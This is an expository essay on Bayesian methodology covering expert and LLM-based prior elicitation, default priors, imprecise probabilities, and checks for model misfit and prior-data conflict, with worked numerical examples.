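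Xiao and colleagues tested PriorWeaver on 17 people who knew some statistics but had never done a Bayesian analysis. Each also used a roulette tool to enter their beliefs about the regression coefficients directly. With the roulette tool, 15 struggled to express what they knew, and ten mostly guessed and adjusted. The participants found PriorWeaver clearer and thought its priors were closer to their beliefs. Those priors also predicted more realistic scores and weights.

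The width of a PriorWeaver prior is harder to defend because it depends on how many imaginary students the program draws per sample. If it drew 200 instead of 50, the prior would be about half as wide, though the user's beliefs would be the same. The tool is therefore better at capturing what people expect than how sure they are. The study also didn't test whether the priors led to more accurate conclusions.

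### Combining experts and testing them

When several experts disagree, the analyst can combine their distributions or ask them to agree on one. The Sheffield Elicitation Framework, developed by Jeremy Oakley and Anthony O'Hagan, takes the second approach. Each expert first gives a private judgement, so that nobody follows the most senior person. A facilitator then shows the group all the judgements and leads a discussion. The experts try to agree on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after listening to them, which is easier than getting them to hold the same opinion.

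Combining experts' distributions mathematically also requires choosing a formula. Suppose one expert expects a drug to help 30% of patients, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, and another expects 42%, with a standard deviation of 10. Averaging the two distributions gives a mean of 36% and a standard deviation of 10.9 points, which is larger than either expert's because it includes their disagreement. A geometric average gives a standard deviation of about 9 points, because it gives more weight to values that both experts find plausible.

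Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) warn against averaging the experts' quantiles. If one expert is confident that a quantity is between 0 and 10, and another that it is between 90 and 100, averaging the end points gives a range of 45 to 55, which both experts consider practically impossible.

Roger Cooke's method, the *classical model*, gives more weight to experts who have shown that they can judge their own uncertainty. Besides the questions of interest, the experts answer "seed" questions from their field, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. Hanea and Nane explain in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model* that each expert gets one score for statistical accuracy and another for informativeness, which is higher for narrower distributions, and that the two scores together determine the expert's weight.

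A simplified calculation shows how the accuracy score works. If an expert gives a 90% range for each of ten seed questions, about one answer should fall outside its range. If five do, the expert is probably overconfident, because someone whose ranges each had a 90% chance of containing the answer would miss five or more only 0.16% of the time.

Many experts fail such tests. *Expert Elicitation*, an article on Cooke's method, covers 33 applications between 2006 and March 2015, in which fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate. Experience in a field evidently does not ensure that someone's stated uncertainty is reliable.

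The benefit of weighting experts by performance is less clear. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* found that performance weighting beat equal weighting in all but one of 33 studies when the same seed questions were used to set the weights and judge the result. On seed questions not used to set the weights, performance-weighted combinations were less statistically accurate than equally weighted ones, but they still scored better in 26 of the 33 studies on an index that rewards both statistical accuracy and informativeness.

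One reason for the loss of accuracy may be that studies use few seed questions, whose answers are already known. An expert whose "90%" ranges contain the truth only 70% of the time still has a 38% chance of missing at most two questions out of ten, and so of passing for a good judge. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) used ten seed questions for a trial in motor neurone disease. Its three experts had eight to 25 years of research experience, and two had helped write the funding application for the trial. The people who know most about a treatment often have a stake in it, which is another reason to test their judgement on seed questions.

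### Language models as experts

Large language models (LLMs) are trained on more text than any expert has read, and they can answer in seconds, so several groups have tried using them as sources of priors. *AutoElicit* (Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi, 2025), for example, combines an LLM's answers to many rewordings of the same question.

*When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (Zou and Liu, 2026) is the most careful test so far of priors elicited from LLMs. Zou and Liu asked LLMs for a prior mean and standard deviation for each coefficient in a regression, then compared the resulting predictions with those from the best of several conventional priors centred on zero. They chose 18 of the problems from public collections by a rule fixed in advance. With 20 observations, the LLM's prior clearly improved predictions on six of these, by 1.7% to 7.4%. It made them worse on four, by 8.8% to 57%, and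 made little difference on the other eight. Two of the four failures were on artificial data whose descriptions did not match how the data were generated. These 18 tests used a small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and stronger models may do better.

The LLM's prior also helped on data the model could not have seen in training. In a test on house sales that New York City recorded in May and June 2026, the prior reduced the prediction error by 5.8% with 20 sales, but the advantage was gone by 100 sales. In three problems based on formulas from physics and economics, which the model had to work out for itself, it got the sign of every relevant coefficient right and gave exactly zero to the irrelevant ones, but it was much less accurate about the sizes.

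The average of 20 LLM answers was no more accurate than a single one, because the errors were nearly the same each time. Their correlation was between 0.92 and 0.99, even across rewordings and across models from different companies. An analyst who treats 20 such answers as 20 independent experts will therefore get a very narrow prior centered on the wrong value. Much of the shared error arose because the LLMs described each predictor's effect on its own, while a regression coefficient describes its effect with the others held fixed. For example, homes with more bathrooms cost much more, but partly because they are bigger.

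LLMs are also poor judges of their own uncertainty. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models for 95% intervals on 400 questions about health, personality and jobs. The intervals contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and settings. Larger models did better, but more reasoning gave no consistent improvement. *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025) found similar overconfidence on rough estimation problems, where asking for a higher confidence level often failed to produce intervals that contained the true value at that rate.

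Hobor and colleagues used *conformal prediction* to correct most of the problem. They used 30% of the questions to work out how much wider the intervals needed to be, then widened the intervals for the remaining questions by that factor. As with Cooke's seed questions, this requires similar questions with known answers.

In other tests, the value of an LLM's prior depended on what it was up against:

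- Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *OpenEstimate*, found that priors from six models were worth about five observations. Adding data to a prior from the model o4-mini usually gave a better estimate than adding the same data to a nearly flat prior. With 30 observations from a health survey, however, it did so only 50.4% of the time.
- Riegler, Hellton and colleagues (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics*, asked three models about heart disease. All three got the direction of every effect right, and all preferred the narrower of the two sets of priors they proposed. For Claude and Gemini, the wider set agreed better with the data.
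- Arai, Selby and colleagues (2025), in *How many patients could we save with LLM priors?*, report that an LLM's prior predicted side effects in a cancer trial as well with 80% of the data as a standard prior did with all of it. But they had picked this prior as the best of twelve on the same trial, and six of the twelve did worse than the standard prior.

An LLM is a better guide to the direction of an effect than to its size, and its stated uncertainty needs correcting. One remedy is to estimate the width of the prior from the data. On an air-quality problem, the LLM's prior made predictions 17.5% worse, and this remedy reduced the harm to 4.3%. But it is a form of empirical Bayes, which Evans rejects. A mixture of the LLM's prior and a cautious one centred on zero avoids this objection if the analyst fixes the starting weights in advance, because Bayes' theorem then shifts the weight towards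 whichever prior predicted the data better. On the public problems, Zou and Liu's mixture never did more than 7.5% worse than the best choice in hindsight.

### Priors derived from the model

Because experts are so often wrong, some Bayesians prefer to derive a *default prior* from the model instead. A uniform prior, which seems the obvious candidate, depends on how one describes the problem. An analyst who puts a uniform prior on a coin's chance of heads, $\theta$, gives probability 1/2 to the claim that $\theta$ is below 1/2. Another analyst, who puts a uniform prior on the chance of two heads in a row, $\theta^2$, gives the same claim a probability of only 1/4.

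The British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys found a rule in 1946 that avoids this. His prior is

$$\pi(\theta) \propto \sqrt{I(\theta)},$$

where $I(\theta)$ is the *Fisher information*, a measure of how sharply the data can distinguish $\theta$ from nearby values. For a fixed number of tosses, the prior is proportional to $1/\sqrt{\theta(1-\theta)}$. Both analysts would now give the claim a probability of 1/2, because the information changes with the description in just the right way.

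For the toxin, write $w_i$ for $p(x_i)(1 - p(x_i))$ at the $i$th log-dose $x_i$. Jeffreys's rule then gives

$$\pi(\beta_1, \beta_2) \propto \sqrt{\sum_{i<j} w_i w_j (x_i - x_j)^2}.$$

This is a proper distribution, and it avoids the fault of the wide normal priors because $w_i$ is close to zero when death is almost certain or almost impossible. But it depends on the doses, just as the Jeffreys prior for a coin depends on the stopping rule. Merely planning to add a fifth dose would change it.

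Jeffreys's rule can also work badly with several parameters. Suppose someone takes two measurements from a bell curve with unknown mean and standard deviation $\sigma$. The rule gives a prior proportional to $1/\sigma^2$, and the resulting 95% interval for the mean contains the true value only 80% of the time. Jeffreys made an exception for such cases and used $1/\sigma$, which gives an interval that contains the true mean 95% of the time.

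The statisticians José Bernardo and James Berger developed *reference priors* to handle such cases systematically. A reference prior is the one that we would expect the data to change most if the experiment could be repeated without limit, with the change measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the prior and the posterior. With a single parameter, this usually gives Jeffreys's prior. With several parameters, the analyst first ranks them by importance. In the bell-curve example, the result is $1/\sigma$.

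Al-Labadi and colleagues reply that it is far better to take the time to elicit a proper prior, because staying within ordinary probability avoids various paradoxes. Many default priors, including $1/\sigma$, are improper. Multiplying an improper prior by 10 leaves the posterior unchanged but makes the marginal likelihood 10 times larger, so an analyst can get any Bayes factor between this model and another by choosing the multiplier.

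Defenders of default priors can answer that interviewing an expert about 500 coefficients is impractical, and that a reference prior is meant as a baseline for seeing how much an expert's opinion has changed the answer, not as a description of anyone's belief. These arguments support using default priors in estimation, where such priors often give intervals with reliable error rates, more strongly than using them to measure evidence for a hypothesis, where the arbitrary constant affects the result.

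### When knowledge is too thin for one prior

In the 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities*, Peter Walley argued that someone who knows very little should not have to choose a single prior. A probability of 0.5 for heads could describe a coin tossed a million times or one never tossed. Walley would instead use a set of priors and report the lowest and highest probabilities they give.

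People can avoid a sure loss without having a single probability for an event. The betting argument for coherence assumes that everyone has one fair price for a ticket, but someone who knows little about a coin might pay at most 40 cents for a ticket that pays \$1 on heads, and sell one for no less than 60 cents. No bookmaker can guarantee a profit from these prices.

In a model that Walley published in 1996, the set for a coin contains beta priors that each count for as much as $s$ tosses, with every possible mean between 0 and 1. After $h$ heads in $n$ tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss lies between

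$$\frac{h}{n+s} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{h+s}{n+s}.$$

With $s = 2$, the range is 0 to 1 before any tosses, 0.57 to 0.86 after four heads in five tosses, and 0.59 to 0.61 after 60 heads in 100, so its width shows how much the analyst has learned.

The analyst still has to choose $s$ and cannot avoid this by including every possible prior. However many heads are observed, some priors put so much weight on the coin nearly always landing tails that their predictions barely change, so the range of predictions would stay at 0 to 1 forever.

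New information can also make the range wider. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and, separately, a second coin about which you know nothing. The probability that the first coin landed heads is exactly 0.5. You then learn that the two coins landed the same way up. The probability that the first landed heads is now equal to the second coin's unknown chance of heads, which could be anything from 0 to 1. Critics find this absurd because you knew more about the first coin before you got the news. Walley's supporters reply that the news links the first coin to something you know nothing about, so you should be less sure of the probability that it landed heads.

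A set of priors also makes it harder to say what the data are evidence for. For example, we can test the hypothesis that a coin is fair against an alternative that gives the chance of heads a beta prior from Walley's set with $s = 2$. If the prior's mean is 0.8, four heads in five tosses give a Bayes factor of about 1.2 against a fair coin. If its mean is 0.2, the same tosses give a Bayes factor of about 3.1 in favour of a fair coin. Evans wants a measure of evidence to show whether the data support a hypothesis or count against it, and here that depends on which prior we choose from the set.

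Many analysts compromise by choosing one prior and checking how much the conclusion changes under others. The US Food and Drug Administration asks for such checks in its 2026 draft guidance on Bayesian drug trials. Penn demonstrates such a check on an invented cancer trial in which 18 of 40 patients responded. Across a grid of priors, the average estimate of the response rate ranged from 33% to 52%, and the probability that the drug beat the 30% target ranged from 0.71 to nearly 1. Penn concludes that the result holds under all the priors, but a regulator who required a probability of 0.95 would approve the drug under some and reject it under others.

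## How can data show that the model or the prior is wrong?

A prior from an overconfident expert or a misinformed language model can distort a conclusion, and so can a false statistical model. Evans therefore wants analysts to check both the prior and the statistical model against the data before drawing inferences. *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict* (Evans and Moshonov, 2006) describes how each can fail. The model fails if the observed data would be surprising under every distribution in it. If the model is acceptable, the prior can still fail by putting most of its probability on parameter values under which the data would be surprising. The paper calls this second failure *prior-data conflict*.

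Some Bayesians object that a prior needs no check if it states someone's honest beliefs. Evans and Moshonov reply that a failed check doesn't oblige anyone to abandon their prior, but that other people who use the analysis will want to know that the check failed.

### Splitting the joint distribution

The model and the prior together give a joint distribution for the parameter and the data, $\pi(\theta) f_\theta(x)$. Evans and Moshonov split it into three factors, using the minimal sufficient statistic $T$. The data determine the value of $T$, so the probability of the data is the probability of that value times the probability of the data given that value:

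$$f_\theta(x) = f_{\theta,T}(T(x))\, f(x \mid T(x)).$$

The last factor does not involve $\theta$, because $T$ is sufficient. The product $\pi(\theta) f_{\theta,T}(T(x))$ is the joint probability of the parameter and the summary. By Bayes' theorem, it equals the prior predictive probability of the summary, $m_T(T(x))$, times the posterior. Therefore

$$\pi(\theta) f_\theta(x) = f(x \mid T(x)) \times m_T(T(x)) \times \pi(\theta \mid T(x)).$$

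The first factor depends only on the model, so the analyst uses it to check the model. The second is the probability of the observed summary under the model and prior, and the analyst uses it to check the prior. The third is the posterior, which the analyst uses for inference.

Suppose the five coin tosses came up heads, heads, tails, heads, heads. The joint probability of a trick coin and this sequence is 1/3 × 0.079 = 0.026. The three factors are 1/5, because the single tail was equally likely to fall on any of the five tosses, 0.236, the probability of four heads in any order, and 0.56, the posterior probability of a trick coin. Their product is also 0.026.

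Some models have a fourth factor, for an ancillary quantity such as the coin flip that chooses between a precise and a crude instrument in David Cox's example. If the crude instrument is chosen when the model gave it only a one-in-a-million chance, that casts doubt on the model but not on the prior. To check the prior, the analyst should consider only the instrument used. With a standard normal prior for the true value, a reading of 3 has a tail probability of 0.03 if the instrument's standard deviation is 1, and 0.998 if it is 1,000.

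### Why the model comes first

If the model is wrong, it has no true parameter value for the prior to miss. A bad model can also make the prior look bad. In an earlier example, the real chance of heads was 0.9, the model allowed only 1/2 and 3/4, and 100 tosses gave 90 heads. The prior predictive probability of a result at least this improbable is less than 0.0001. The prior would fail its check, although no prior on those two values could have made 90 heads likely.

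This example also shows a gap in the factorisation. Given 90 heads, the first factor concerns only their order, so checking it would not reveal the fault if the order looked random. To find the fault, the analyst must also compare the number of heads with each distribution in the model. Even a coin with a 3/4 chance of heads gives 90 or more only about once in 7,000 series.

In 1980, the British statistician George Box proposed checking the model and the prior together by comparing the whole data set with its prior predictive distribution. Evans (2007), in *Comment*, considers this illogical unless the analyst believes that the parameter was drawn at random from the prior. Otherwise, the analyst is claiming that the data came from one distribution in the model, and should test that claim.

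A joint check can also miss a serious conflict. Suppose 20 measurements come from a normal distribution with variance 1, and the prior for its mean is standard normal. The measurements average 3, and their squared deviations from the average add up to 19, which is what the model would lead us to expect. For the joint check, the analyst calculates

$$19 + \frac{20 \times 3^2}{21} = 27.6$$

and compares this with a chi-squared distribution with 20 degrees of freedom. The tail probability is 0.12, which is no cause for alarm. Yet an average of 3 is very surprising under this prior, with a tail probability of only 0.003. The joint check hides this by combining it with 19 unsurprising pieces of information about the scatter. A sample that averaged 0, with squared deviations adding up to 27.6, would get the same 0.12 even though its average is exactly what the prior predicts.

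Bayarri and Castellanos (2007) concluded that a check with an informative prior could not separate a bad prior from a bad model, and they preferred priors that need little specification. Evans replied that the factorisation was designed to separate those two faults.

### Three switches in twenty trials

The textbook *Bayesian Data Analysis* uses a series of 20 yes-or-no trials to show how to check a model. The results, in order, are two ones, five zeros, five ones and eight zeros, so they switch only three times. The model assumes that the trials are independent and that each has the same chance $\theta$ of being a one, but such long runs make independence doubtful.

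The minimal sufficient statistic is the number of ones. Given that there are 7, the model makes all 77,520 possible orders equally probable, whatever $\theta$ is. The analyst can therefore count the orders with three switches or fewer:

| Switches | Number of orders | How they arise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | All the ones come first, or all the zeros |
| 2 | 18 | One block of ones splits the zeros (12 ways), or one block of zeros splits the ones (6 ways) |
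| 3 | 144 | Ones and zeros each form two blocks (6 × 12 ways), starting with either |

The probability of at most three switches is therefore

$$\frac{2 + 18 + 144}{77{,}520} = \frac{164}{77{,}520} = 0.002.$$

This is a strong reason to doubt the model, and the calculation requires neither a prior nor an estimate of $\theta$. But it doesn't identify the fault, which may be that the trials influence each other or that the chance of a one drifted over time.

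### Posterior predictive checks

Most Bayesians use a different method, the *posterior predictive check*, which Gelman, Meng and Stern (1996) helped to establish. The analyst draws a parameter value from the posterior, uses it to simulate a new data set of the same size, and repeats this many times. The posterior predictive p-value is the proportion of simulated data sets that are at least as extreme as the real one. With $S$ for the number of switches, it is

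$$P\{S(x^{\text{rep}}) \le S(x) \mid x\},$$

where $x^{\text{rep}}$ is a simulated data set.

With a uniform prior on $\theta$, the exact value for the 20 trials is 0.029, about 14 times as large as the conditional probability. It is larger because the simulated series don't all have 7 ones, and a series with few ones can't have many switches. Simulations with three ones or fewer contribute about 85% of the 0.029.

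In *Checking the asumption of independence in binomial trials using posterior predictive checking*, Ladislas Nalborczyk uses a posterior predictive check to test whether attendance at 90 appointments for a psychology experiment was independent from one appointment to the next. Participants turned up for 55 of them, and the sequence switched between presence and absence 28 times, compared with an average of 42 in simulations that assumed independence. The posterior predictive p-value was 0.007. If only sequences with exactly 55 attendances are counted, the probability of 28 or fewer switches is 0.0007, ten times smaller than that p-value. Nalborczyk attributes the long runs to the time of day, since people were less likely to come early in the morning, around lunchtime or late in the afternoon.

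### The charge of using the data twice

A posterior predictive check fits the model to the data, then compares the fitted model with the same data. Suppose all 20 trials had been ones, and the analyst wanted to check whether this number was surprising. The posterior would move so far towards $\theta = 1$ that a new series of 20 would also be all ones with probability 21/41, or about 0.51. The model could hardly fail the check, because it was fitted to the number being checked.

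If a model is true, ordinary p-values from continuous data are spread evenly between 0 and 1, but posterior predictive p-values tend to gather around 1/2, as Tesso and Vehtari (2026) explain in their review of the dispute in *LOO-PIT predictive model checking*. Small posterior predictive p-values are therefore rarer than their size suggests, so the check misses faults. M. J. Bayarri and James Berger, and separately James Robins, Aad van der Vaart and Valérie Ventura, drew attention to this problem in 2000.

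In a series of 20 trials with 7 ones, four switches give a posterior predictive p-value of 0.075. An analyst who rejects independence when the p-value is below 0.05 will therefore reject it only after three or fewer switches, which occur in just 0.2% of independent series with 7 ones. The conditional check would also reject independence after four switches (p = 0.010) or five (p = 0.035).

Evans thinks people use the phrase "double use of the data" too freely. Computing a posterior and then finding its peak uses the data twice in some sense, but is harmless. Double use causes problems when an analyst fits a model using one aspect of the data and then checks the model against that same aspect. Conditioning on the number of ones prevents this, because the check uses only the information that remains in the data once that number is known.

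Gelman (2014), in *Discussion with Sander Greenland on posterior predictive checks*, denies that posterior predictive p-values have a calibration problem. On this view, such a p-value is the probability that new data would be more extreme than the observed data, and 0.029 is a correct value for that probability. Gelman also prefers graphs to p-values, and asks whether the aim is to reject models at a fixed rate or to explore how they fail to fit the data.

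This is a good defence when the check is used for exploration, because anyone who sees a plot of simulated switch counts, most of them well above three, will learn what is wrong with the model. But under Evans's standard we accept a model unless the data contradict it, so we need to know how often a true model would fail the check. We can't get that rate from a posterior predictive p-value of 0.029, and a value of 0.2 for some other feature of the data could be just as alarming.

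The conditional check does provide it, but is often unavailable. In complicated models, the minimal sufficient statistic may be the whole data set, which leaves nothing for checking the model, or the conditional distribution may be too hard to calculate. In those cases, Evans would accept methods that approximate the factorisation in large samples. He suspects that Bayarri and Berger's remedy is one such method. It removes the information in the test quantity from the posterior before predicting that quantity. Robins and colleagues instead adjust the p-value so that it has the right distribution in large samples.

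### Checks on held-out data

The simplest way to avoid using data twice is to fit the model to one part and test it on the other. The first ten of the 20 trials include five ones, so a uniform prior becomes a beta posterior with parameters 6 and 6. The last ten trials contain a single switch. Under this posterior, the probability of at most one switch in ten new trials is 0.046. This check is fair but weaker than the conditional one, because it uses the first ten trials only to estimate $\theta$, even though they also contain few switches.

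Tesso and Vehtari report that Moran and colleagues tested such a method in 2024 and found it better at detecting faults than posterior predictive checks with adjusted p-values. But they warn that fitting a model to much less data can make faults harder to detect.

*Leave-one-out* checks keep nearly all the data for fitting. As in leave-one-out cross-validation, the analyst predicts each observation from all the others, but then calculates the predictive probability of a value no larger than the one observed. If the model is right, these probabilities should be spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1. If they cluster near both ends, the model's predictions are too narrow.

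When each measurement is predicted from the others, the resulting percentiles are not independent, though statisticians often test whether they are evenly distributed as if they were. Suppose there are only two measurements, from a normal distribution with known variance and a flat prior on its mean. If the first measurement lies at the 90th percentile of the prediction made from the second, the second must lie at the 10th percentile of the prediction made from the first. The two percentiles always add up to 100, even though each is evenly distributed.

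Tesso and Vehtari prove that this dependence fades as the sample grows, but that it remains important when the model has many effective parameters relative to the number of observations. They propose three tests that allow for it. Each test computes a separate p-value, $p_i$, at each of $n$ points and combines them as

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \tan\{(0.5 - p_i)\pi\}.$$

Very small p-values make this average very large. If the $p_i$ are uniformly distributed, each term has a Cauchy distribution. The tails of this distribution are so heavy that correlations between the terms barely affect how often the average is very large, so the analyst can calculate an overall p-value without knowing the correlations.

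Tesso and Vehtari measured false alarms by simulating data from 50 groups 5,000 times, each time fitting a model that described the data well. A test at the 5% level should have rejected the model in 5% of the repetitions.

| Test | Very flexible curve, 10 observations per group | Less flexible curve, 15 observations per group |
|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov, assuming independence | 0.2% | 0.1% |
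| Anderson–Darling, assuming independence | 0.4% | 5.6% |
| PIET-C (new) | 4.8% | 5.2% |
| POT-C (new) | 0.6% | 6.8% |
| PRIT-C (new) | 0.1% | 4.2% |

Only PIET-C stayed close to 5% throughout. It was also much better than rival methods at detecting data with heavier tails than the model assumed. But when the data had lighter tails than the model, the new tests' power fell to zero. PIET-C failed there because its separate p-value for a leave-one-out probability $u$ reduces to twice the smaller of $u$ and $1-u$, so the test detects values too close to 0 or 1, and light tails produce too few of these.

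This kind of leave-one-out check would also miss the problem with the 20 trials. When the analyst leaves out a one, the other 19 trials contain 6 ones, wherever the missing trial was in the series. So the predictions would be the same if the ones and zeros had alternated as often as possible. A check can expose a model's error only if it tests the feature the model gets wrong, so Evans advises choosing the relevant checks before seeing the data, rather than searching for defects afterwards.

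### Checking the prior

Once the model has passed, the analyst can compare the observed summary with its prior predictive distribution. Evans and Moshonov use the tail probability

$$M_T\{m_T(t) \le m_T(T(x))\},$$

where $M_T$ is the prior predictive distribution of the summary and $m_T$ its density. This is the probability, before seeing any data, of a summary no more probable than the one observed. A small value indicates prior-data conflict.

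In the example with 20 measurements, the summary is their average. Under the prior, the true mean has variance 1, and the average differs from it by an error with variance 1/20. The prior predictive distribution of the average is therefore normal with mean 0 and variance 1.05. For an observed average of 3, the tail probability is

$$2\left\{1 - \Phi\left(\frac{3}{\sqrt{1.05}}\right)\right\} = 0.003.$$

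The check has to allow for the error in the estimate, so it can't use only the estimate's distance from the centre of the prior, although that would be simpler. A single measurement of 3 has a tail probability as high as 0.03 because it could easily have come from a true mean closer to 0.

Evans and Jang (2011), in *A limit result for the prior predictive applied to checking for prior-data conflict*, worked out what happens as the data accumulate. Under general conditions,

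$$M_T\{m_T(t) \le m_T(T(x))\} \to \Pi\{\pi(\theta) \le \pi(\theta_{\text{true}})\},$$

where $\Pi$ is the prior probability. The limit is the prior probability of all values that the prior considered no more plausible than the true one. If the true mean is 3, this is 0.0027, and if it is 1, it is 0.32. More data therefore make the check more accurate, but they don't drive the result to 0 or 1.

A low result shows that the truth lies where the prior put little probability, which is useful to know even if the expert was unlucky rather than careless. It doesn't prove that the expert reasoned badly. If someone drew true means from a standard normal distribution, 5% of them would eventually give a result below 0.05, even though a standard normal prior would be exactly right.

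Evans rejects p-values as measures of evidence, yet he uses tail probabilities here. Evans and Moshonov say they use one for convenience and because they know of no clear alternative. Evans's main complaint about p-values, that they can't provide evidence for a hypothesis, matters less here because the check only has to detect a contradiction. But because of this limitation, a high tail probability is not evidence for the prior.

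### Choices that change the result

The stopping rule can affect the prior check even when it doesn't affect the posterior. Suppose we see 9 heads and 3 tails and use a uniform prior on the chance of heads. If the plan was to toss 12 times, the check gives a tail probability of 1, because the prior predictive distribution makes all 13 possible numbers of heads equally likely. If the plan was to stop at the third tail, Evans and Moshonov's formula gives 0.25. They explain that someone who plans to stop at the third tail assumes that tails can occur, while a uniform prior puts some probability on coins that almost never land tails. Evans can accept this difference because he applies the likelihood principle only after the model and prior have passed their checks.

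The result can also depend on how the analyst writes the summary, which is a more awkward problem. If the 20 measurements averaged −3 instead of 3, the tail probability would again be 0.003. But the exponential of the average is also a minimal sufficient statistic, because either number determines the other. Using the exponential changes the density and raises the tail probability to 0.19, so the same prior and data now pass the check. Evans and Jang (2012), in *Weak Informativity and the Information in One Prior Relative to Another*, acknowledge this problem and use a corrected version of the check.

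Nott, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Checking for prior-data conflict using prior to posterior divergences*, avoid the problem by measuring how far the posterior has moved from the prior. They then calculate how often data from the prior predictive distribution would move it at least that far. The result is the same whichever sufficient statistic the analyst uses, because the posterior is the same. In the normal example, the movement depends on how far the average is from 0, so averages of 3 and −3 both give a probability of 0.003.

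When a prior covers several parameters, checking them separately can help show which part of the prior conflicts with the data. Evans and Moshonov simulated 20 measurements from a standard normal distribution, then analysed them with a prior that centred the mean on 50. A check based on the sample average gave 0.002, while one based on the sample variance gave 0.48. The conflict therefore came from where the prior centred the mean, not from what it implied about the spread.

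A model with two ancillaries also allows separate checks. Evans and Moshonov count a conflict found with either ancillary as a conflict, so they don't need to choose between them. This is reasonable if each check examines a different aspect of the prior, but every extra check increases the chance of a false alarm.

### Does the conflict affect the conclusion?

A prior can conflict with the data and still make little difference to the posterior. Noa Kallioinen, Aki Vehtari and colleagues developed *power-scaling* to measure how much the prior and the likelihood affect the posterior. The analyst raises the prior density to a power $\alpha$ close to 1, rescales it to make it a probability distribution, and measures how much the posterior changes. The analyst then raises the likelihood to a power in the same way and measures the change again. A power above 1 strengthens the prior or likelihood,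 and a power below 1 weakens it.

For the 20 measurements that average 3, scaling the standard normal prior gives a posterior mean of

$$\frac{20 \times 3}{20 + \alpha}.$$

The posterior mean is 2.86 with the original prior. Raising the prior to the power $\alpha = 2$, a larger change than analysts normally use but easier to follow, lowers the mean to 2.73, a shift of about 0.6 posterior standard deviations. Doubling the power of the likelihood instead raises it to 2.93. If the data had averaged 0.5, well within the range the prior predicted, doubling the prior's power would have moved the posterior mean by only 0.1 standard deviations.

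If the posterior is sensitive to changes in both the prior and the likelihood, this suggests that the prior and the data disagree. If it is sensitive to the prior but hardly at all to the likelihood, the data are probably too weak to have much influence. Neither pattern proves that something is wrong, since an analyst who deliberately uses strong prior knowledge should expect some sensitivity to it.

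In large samples, the tail probability can be small even when power-scaling the prior barely changes the posterior. With 2,000 measurements averaging 3, the tail probability is still 0.003, but doubling the prior's power moves the posterior mean by only 0.07 standard deviations. The expert was just as wrong, but the error now hardly affects the estimate. In small samples it can matter a great deal. Al-Labadi and Evans (2015) found in *Optimal Robustness Results for Some Bayesian Procedures* that even Evans's own inferences, which are in a certain sense the least sensitive to small changes in the prior, can be very sensitive to them when the prior conflicts with the data.

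### The toxicity experiment passes

The factorisation is little help in checking the logistic model for the 20 animals. Beyond the four death counts, the data record only which animals died in each group, and this has no bearing on the shape of the curve. If the log-doses had been equally spaced, the counts (0, 1, 3, 5) and (0, 0, 5, 4) would have had proportional likelihoods, so the minimal sufficient statistic would have been a shorter summary than the four counts. The remaining information could then have helped to test the curve.

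Al-Labadi and colleagues rely on a separate test that they ran in earlier work. They started with a uniform prior over all possible combinations of the four death rates and found overwhelming evidence in favour of the logistic model. But the S-shaped curve based on the normal distribution fits the same counts just as well, so passing the test doesn't show that the logistic curve is the true one. With only five animals in each group, many similar curves would pass.

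To check the elicited prior, Al-Labadi and colleagues used simulation to estimate the prior predictive probability of each of the $6^4 = 1{,}296$ possible sets of death counts. They then added up the probabilities that were no greater than that of the observed set. The total was 0.41, so there was no sign of prior-data conflict.

Yet they also found that the best estimate of the slope lies outside the range where the prior put nearly all its probability. They explain that the check only shows that the data are consistent with some of the curves that were plausible under the prior, and that there were too few animals to reveal the conflict. For example, the prior made a slope of 8 almost impossible, but if the true slope were 8 and the true intercept 1, the most probable result of the experiment would be the same counts that passed the check.

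## What may be done when a check fails?

The toxicity experiment passed its checks, partly because checks on data from only 20 animals can detect little. When a check does fail, most analysts change the model or the prior and analyse the same data again. This is often sensible, but Bayes' theorem does not justify it, and it can make the new conclusion look more secure than it is.

### Conditioning cannot add a hypothesis

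Conditioning moves probability among hypotheses that already have some. In the earlier example of 90 heads in 100 tosses, the analyst's model allowed only 1/2 and 3/4 as the chance of heads. A chance of 0.9 therefore had a prior probability of zero, and zero times any likelihood is zero. Gelman and Shalizi write in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010) that, for an ideal Bayesian, the truth must be "always already partially believed before it can become known".

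With a false model, more data may not lead to a stable answer. Suppose a coin is fair but the model allows only 1/4 and 3/4 as the probability of heads. Each head triples the odds on 3/4 and each tail divides them by three. After 1,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 20, which gives odds of more than three billion to one in favor of one of the two values. But heads and tails will keep overtaking each other, so the analyst will forever alternate between being nearly certain of one false value and nearly certain of the other.

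An analyst who adds a hypothesis after seeing the data must also choose its prior after seeing the data. Suppose the new hypothesis is that the coin was bound to produce exactly the 100 results observed. This hypothesis gives the observed sequence a probability of 1, while a coin with a 0.9 chance of heads gives it a probability of about $8 \times 10^{-15}$. Even with a prior of one in a million, the new hypothesis is then about 130 million times as probable as the 0.9 coin.

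Nobody could have singled out that sequence beforehand, so a prior fixed in advance would have had to cover all $2^{100}$ possible sequences. If they shared half the prior probability equally and the 0.9 coin had the other half, the same data would make the 0.9 coin about $10^{16}$ times as probable as the sequence that fits. Both calculations use the same likelihoods, but only the second uses a prior that someone could have chosen without knowing the results.

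### Listing the alternatives in advance

The British statistician Dennis Lindley advised people to give some probability to every serious alternative from the start. The underlying principle, which he called *Cromwell's rule*, is that only logical truths should have a probability of 1 and only logical falsehoods a probability of 0. The name comes from Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland to think it possible that they were mistaken.

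Even a small prior probability can be enough for a model to become the most probable one as data accumulate. If the analyst had given the 0.9 coin a prior of one in a million, it would still have been improbable after 90 heads in 100 tosses. But the odds in its favor would have been about 6 to 1 after 180 heads in 200, and more than 8,000 to 1 after 270 in 300. On this view, model checking does not need to be a separate step. An analyst who is willing to consider another model should include it and recalculate the posterior.

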